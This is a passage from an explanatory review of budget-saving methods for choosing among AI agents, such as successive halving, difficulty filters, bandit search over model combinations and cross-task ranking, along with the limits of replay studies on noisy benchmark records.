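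USACO is the most demanding of the seven tests because its 307 queries separate the largest share of agent pairs. On USACO, the halving method cost only 24 cents less than random queries. Srinivasan and Menzies note that halving's advantage narrows when only the exact best agent counts, so the savings on the other benchmarks may come partly from a target that also accepts near-best agents.

### When the price of a run is unknown

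These results assume that the evaluator can look up the cost of a run before selecting it and skip runs that would exceed the remaining budget. This is possible with recorded runs but not with live agents, so Srinivasan and Menzies repeated the simulations with costs revealed only after each run. They also counted a missing recommendation as a failure.

Halving then had the lowest average spending on four of the seven benchmarks. Random queries did best on USACO, the mid-range filter on SciCode and D2H on GAIA. In the 10% test on SWE-bench Verified Mini, halving went over budget every time, but by an average of only $3.04 out of $540, about the price of one run. Policies that buy complete passes overshoot by more, because one decision commits the evaluator to dozens of runs.

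Filtering queries by difficulty can also lead an evaluator to misjudge what the chosen agent will cost to use. Srinivasan and Menzies tested an "oracle" version of the mid-range filter, which uses the true pass rates from the full matrix. At a 10% budget, it underestimated the cost of a complete pass by 20.4% on SWE-bench Verified Mini and by 16.6% on CORE-Bench, because it leaves out the hardest queries, which are the most expensive. A buyer with a fixed budget for running the agent could then pick one that exceeds it.

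The practical version of the filter, which starts with random cells and sometimes has to pick cells outside the band, underestimated the cost by only 2.7% on SWE-bench Verified Mini. With a separate random sample used to estimate costs, the oracle version's estimate was within 1% of the actual cost on that benchmark but still 15% too low on SciCode.

Published costs are unreliable. HAL listed one 50-query pass at $489.29, while Srinivasan and Menzies put it at $41.76. The token totals suggest that HAL counted cached text twice. For 16 passes with the model o3, the listed costs were five times what they would be at current prices, because the provider has since cut its rates.

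### Choosing models for the roles in an agent

An agent often has several parts, such as a planner that breaks up a question and a solver that looks things up. If each of these two parts can use any of nine models, there are 81 possible agents, and testing them all on 200 queries takes about 16,000 runs. Hua, Karne and colleagues (2026) compared ten search methods for this problem in *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report*, averaging each method's results over 50 random seeds.

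The tests used four benchmarks of about 200 queries each. HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from several documents, and the agent has a planner and a solver with search tools. In MathQA, one model answers and another criticizes, with up to three retries. BFCL tests how well a single model uses software tools over several turns. In GPQA Diamond, a single model answers science questions, so the benchmark tests models, not agents.

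The table gives the average accuracy of the chosen candidate. Both versions of UCB-E used 20% of the full number of runs. Epsilon-LUCB, which keeps testing the current leader against its most plausible rival, stopped by itself after 380 to 478 runs on average.

| Benchmark | Candidates | Best candidate | UCB-E | UCB-E-LRF | Epsilon-LUCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 81 | 74.3% | 73.5% | 65.3% | 69.7% |
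| MathQA | 81 | 98.8% | 98.4% | 91.9% | 97.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 74.8% | 73.9% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| BFCL | 9 | 70.0% | 69.9% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

UCB-E, which tests the candidate with the highest sum of average score and allowance for uncertainty, came within a point of the best on every benchmark. It used 80% fewer runs than testing everything but cost only 62–76% less, because the best candidates tend to use expensive models and UCB-E runs those the most. The gap can be much larger. On BFCL, UCB-E used half of the runs but cost $73.10, only 14% less than the $84.80 for all of them, because one model accounted for most of the total cost.

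UCB-E-LRF also predicts missing scores and runs each candidate on the queries whose predicted scores are least certain. It did worse than plain UCB-E on all four benchmarks at this budget. On HotpotQA, the candidates it picked scored 67.8% on average with 10% of the runs, but 61.5% with 50%. More runs should reduce noise, so the predictions or the choice of queries probably biased the scores. Hua and colleagues blame the low-rank model, which they say was too rigid for the patterns in these scores.

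Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest accuracy of any model on its own, but it was a poor planner on HotpotQA. All nine agents that used it as the planner ranked between 71st and 79th out of 81, with about 32% accuracy. It tended to answer from memory without calling the solver. The best agent used a small model, Ministral 3 8B, as the planner and Opus as the solver. A language model asked to guess the best combination chose an agent that scored 34%. Eliminating models based on separate tests could therefore remove parts of the best agent, or keep models that work badly together.

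The study defines the best candidate by its score on the same 200 or so queries. Finding the exact winner has little value when the top candidates tie or nearly tie. The top two on MathQA were 0.02 points apart, and three models tied for first place on BFCL, one of them 32 times cheaper than Opus.

### Ranking agents across very different tasks

Lanctot and colleagues studied a broader version of the problem, using game-playing agents instead of language models. In each round, an algorithm picks a task and two agents, receives both scores and updates its ranking. They compared up to 17 algorithms, first on artificial data with eight agents and 50 tasks, then on eight agents and 57 Atari games. They drew each Atari score at random from a normal distribution with the agent's published average and spread.

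Simply averaging scores on random tasks did very well on the artificial data but worst of all on Atari. The figures below are errors in finding and ordering the top three agents, averaged over 10,000 rounds, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst possible).

| Method | Artificial data, tasks mostly agree | Artificial data, tasks often disagree | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.242 |
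| Upper confidence bounds | 0.003 | 0.046 | 0.242 |
| Elo ratings | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.012 | 0.063 | 0.019 |
| Proportional representation | 0.009 | 0.037 | 0.045 |

Elo, the chess rating system, and Soft Condorcet Optimization both use only who won each comparison. The true ranking for Atari was also based on order, as it was the one that disagreed least with the 57 separate game rankings. An agent can top that ranking by being slightly ahead in most games, while an agent that is far ahead in a few games can have a higher average. Averaging would therefore probably have converged on a different ranking, even with more runs. Between two agents, this conflict can arise when scores allow partial credit, but not when they are pass/fail.

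Only three of the 17 algorithms used earlier results to choose tasks. Two were versions of Nash averaging, which concentrates on tasks where the agents do badly. The version in the first artificial test had an error of 0.124 when results mostly agreed across tasks, about 40 times that of simple averaging, because it picked unrepresentative tasks. The third algorithm, proportional representation, aims to choose a small set of tasks that reflects the differences among all of them. It did best when results often disagreed across tasks. Lanctot and colleagues leave most forms of adaptive task selection to future work and report no separate result for finding only the best agent.

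### Choosing queries from their descriptions alone

A team with a new, private set of queries has no earlier agents' results to learn from. Asgari and colleagues tested how well such a team can use the text of the queries to choose among them. They compared fourteen selection strategies that use no agent's results, including random sampling, on ten agent benchmarks with records for 12 to 101 agents each.

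The study's goals were to estimate one agent's success rate and find its failures early, not to pick the best agent. The results are still relevant because most of these strategies select the same queries for every agent.

For estimating success rates, the best strategy overall was Category Partition. It groups queries by features such as the repository, the length of the text and whether it includes an error message, then takes one from each group in turn. With 20% of the queries, it had the lowest error on five of the ten benchmarks. Its error was 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 3.3 for random sampling, and 4.4 on CORE-Bench, compared with 9.3. But it did much worse than random sampling on USACO, with an error of 13.8 points compared with 4.2.

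The strategies that were best at finding failures used a language model to judge how hard each query was. On SWE-bench Verified, a typical agent failed 53 of the 100 queries chosen this way, compared with 27 when they were chosen at random. But the success rate estimated from the queries judged hard was off by 25.8 points, and testing each agent cost $80 instead of $45 because hard queries take longer. Judging the difficulty of all the queries in the ten benchmarks cost about $45.50 with Claude Sonnet 5 and $0.93 with the older GPT-4o mini.

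Hard queries could help to choose between agents on an easy benchmark. If two typical agents failed independently, they would disagree on about 40% of random SWE-bench Verified queries and 50% of those the judge selected. On SWE-Bench Pro, which is already difficult, they would disagree on about 40% of random queries and 12% of the judge's selection, because typical agents failed 94% of the selected queries. A selection by difficulty should therefore match the agents' ability, which an evaluator can't judge without any results. A few runs on random queries would give a rough estimate.

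Asgari and colleagues also tried a version of the mid-range filter that does use other agents' results. Its estimates of success rates were less accurate than those from random sampling, and the difference was statistically significant. This fits Ndzomga's finding that the filter can rank agents well even when it misestimates their scores.

### Targeted queries or simple elimination

On HAL's records, dropping weak agents reduced cost more than choosing better queries. Compared with running every agent on random queries, halving cut the cost of reaching the target on SWE-bench Verified Mini by 53%, and the mid-range filter cut it by 13%. On USACO and CORE-Bench, the filter cost more than random queries. However, its cost included estimating query difficulty, whereas Ndzomga's version took its estimates from earlier agents' results at no extra cost.

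More elaborate rules didn't help either. Srinivasan and Menzies modified D2H to favor cheap runs and queries that some agents had solved and others had failed. With a quarter of the full budget, the share of acceptable choices fell from 96.8% to 92.5% on SWE-bench Verified Mini, from 96.4% to 84.1% on USACO and from 83.8% to 76.9% on CORE-Bench. They made both changes together, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from targeting the queries. UCB-E-LRF's poor results are also hard to interpret, because it changes both which queries are run and how scores are computed.

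The best evidence for targeting comes from *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which studies programs that repeatedly rewrite an agent's scaffold and test each new version. In a replay of 24 such searches, the researchers ran the first ten versions on all 300 queries and identified the queries with the most mixed results. They tested each later version on only 60 queries. The table shows how often they ranked two versions correctly when their scores on all 300 queries were at most three points apart.

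| How the 60 queries were chosen | Close pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Random, separate for each version | 62.6% |
| Random, same for all versions | 64.9% |
| Informative, separate for each version | 67.4% |
| Informative, same for all versions | 73.2% |

Informative queries and shared queries each helped, and combining them helped most. All four rows use a statistical model to estimate full scores from the 60 results. Plain averages on the shared informative queries did somewhat worse, at 69.8%, because the first ten versions had scores from all 300 queries and the later ones only from a selected set.

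This setting favors targeting. The candidates are similar, so an evaluator can learn a lot about the rest from the first ten, and the effort of learning which queries are informative is spread over 80 versions. An evaluator choosing once among eight unrelated agents has neither advantage.

Elimination and targeting also reduce different kinds of waste. Halving saves the runs that would have gone to D through H, so it helps most when there are many weak candidates, like the 34 agents in HAL's software-repair records. It doesn't remove the 85% of queries on which A and B get the same result. If a filter doubled the share of discordant queries from 15% to 30% and A still won two-thirds of them, ordering A and B correctly 95% of the time would take about 80 shared queries instead of 160. But if A won only 60% of the discordant queries in the filtered set, it would take about 220, more than with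 no filter. A targeted set is therefore worth using only if the better agent wins about as large a share of the discordant queries as it does in the full pool.

For a one-off choice, simple elimination on random queries is the safer default, since it needs no earlier results and can't skew the mix of tasks. If reliable pass rates from similar agents are already available, evaluators can add targeted queries for the last few candidates. EvalAlloc, the full method from Luo and colleagues, takes a similar approach. It tests new scaffolds mainly on a shared set of informative queries, then uses halving to choose the final one. In new searches on four benchmarks, it usually achieved a better average score on separate test queries than complete testing, using about half the runs. The scaffolds answered questions or followed written instructions using one small model, so the result may not carry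 over to long software tasks.

### What replay studies leave out

A replay study uses the same recorded scores to choose an agent and to check whether that choice was right. If an agent solved a query by luck in the recorded run, it will solve that query in every simulation, and the luck counts as ability. An evaluator who saw every recorded score would always pick the right agent in a replay, but a different agent could score best in new runs.

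In the running example, A would outscore B on 48 shared queries only about 82% of the time. In the other 18% of cases, B would have the best recorded score on a benchmark of that size, and choosing A would count as an error in a replay study. The 60.5% success rate on SWE-bench Verified Mini is therefore how often halving found the agent with the best recorded score, which may not be the agent that would do best on a buyer's work.

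*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two scaffolds. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between passes, even though each pass covered 500 queries. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a two-point improvement with 500 queries takes about nine complete passes, and detecting a one-point improvement takes about 36. On 48 queries, the same randomness would make scores vary about three times as much.

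The randomness can be concentrated in certain queries, which may be the ones a selection rule favors most. In *AgentLens* (2026), a coding agent attempted 32 test scenarios five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. If two agents disagree on one of those 16 in a single recorded pass, the disagreement may be entirely due to chance. A rule trained on such records to pick queries where agents disagree could therefore choose queries with erratic results instead of queries that separate good agents from bad ones.

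Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, studied programs that improve an agent by rewriting its prompts, instructions or memory and keeping whichever version scores higher. They tested these choices with a very large number of fresh runs. On Terminal-Bench, they compared 100 sets of written instructions for the same agent on 11 tasks. With one run of each version per task, the higher scorer was the better version 49.7% of the time, no better than chance.

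The errors also built up over several rounds. The recorded scores rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points, but when Zeng and colleagues reran every version eight times per task, the real change ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2. A replay would have missed this because it counts the recorded scores as the true ones, including those that were lucky. These candidates differed much less than the agents on HAL, where the weakest are easy to eliminate even with noisy results, so the finding is more relevant to the last round of halving than to the first.

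Records with several attempts per query allow a more realistic replay. *DeltaSelect* (2026), a method for comparing two versions of a coding agent, draws one of four published outcomes for each task in each simulated test. The same approach would work with Terminal-Bench, whose leaderboard requires at least five attempts per task. HAL has few repeated passes, which Srinivasan and Menzies say limits what they can conclude about randomness.

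A small benchmark can also make a replay too demanding. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) measured how many queries a partial test needs to agree with the full test on which of two agents is better. Huang allowed 5% wrong verdicts in each direction, let a quarter of the comparisons remain undecided, and required a balanced mix of tasks. AppWorld, a test of using apps, needed 15% of its queries, and tau-bench needed 25%. SWE-bench Verified needed 90%, and even 95% was not enough on SWE-bench Lite.

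In these tests, an agent won if it led by even one query in the complete record, so a partial test had to reproduce differences that might reverse if the agents ran every query again. When Huang required a lead of five or ten points, SWE-bench Lite needed fewer queries. Huang also states that the results describe these records and don't predict how agents will do on future tasks.

By the time a study has a complete matrix of results, many of the models in it are out of date, and a team usually wants to test new versions of its own agent. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) compares stored results, fixed subsets and adaptive tests on successive versions of one agent in commercial use. Most other work uses results from unrelated models, whose pattern of failures may be quite different from that of successive versions of one agent.

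Live use of these methods has begun, mainly in programs that improve agents automatically. *Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* (2026) applies a form of successive halving to new scaffolds. Each round runs all the remaining candidates on the same new batch of tasks, along with the scaffold they were derived from, which is kept to the end as a reference. For choosing among finished agents, Srinivasan and Menzies suggest a trial on a software team's own backlog of bugs, with people reviewing the repairs. They developed their methods and tested every policy on the same HAL records, so even the ranking of the policies needs checking on new data.
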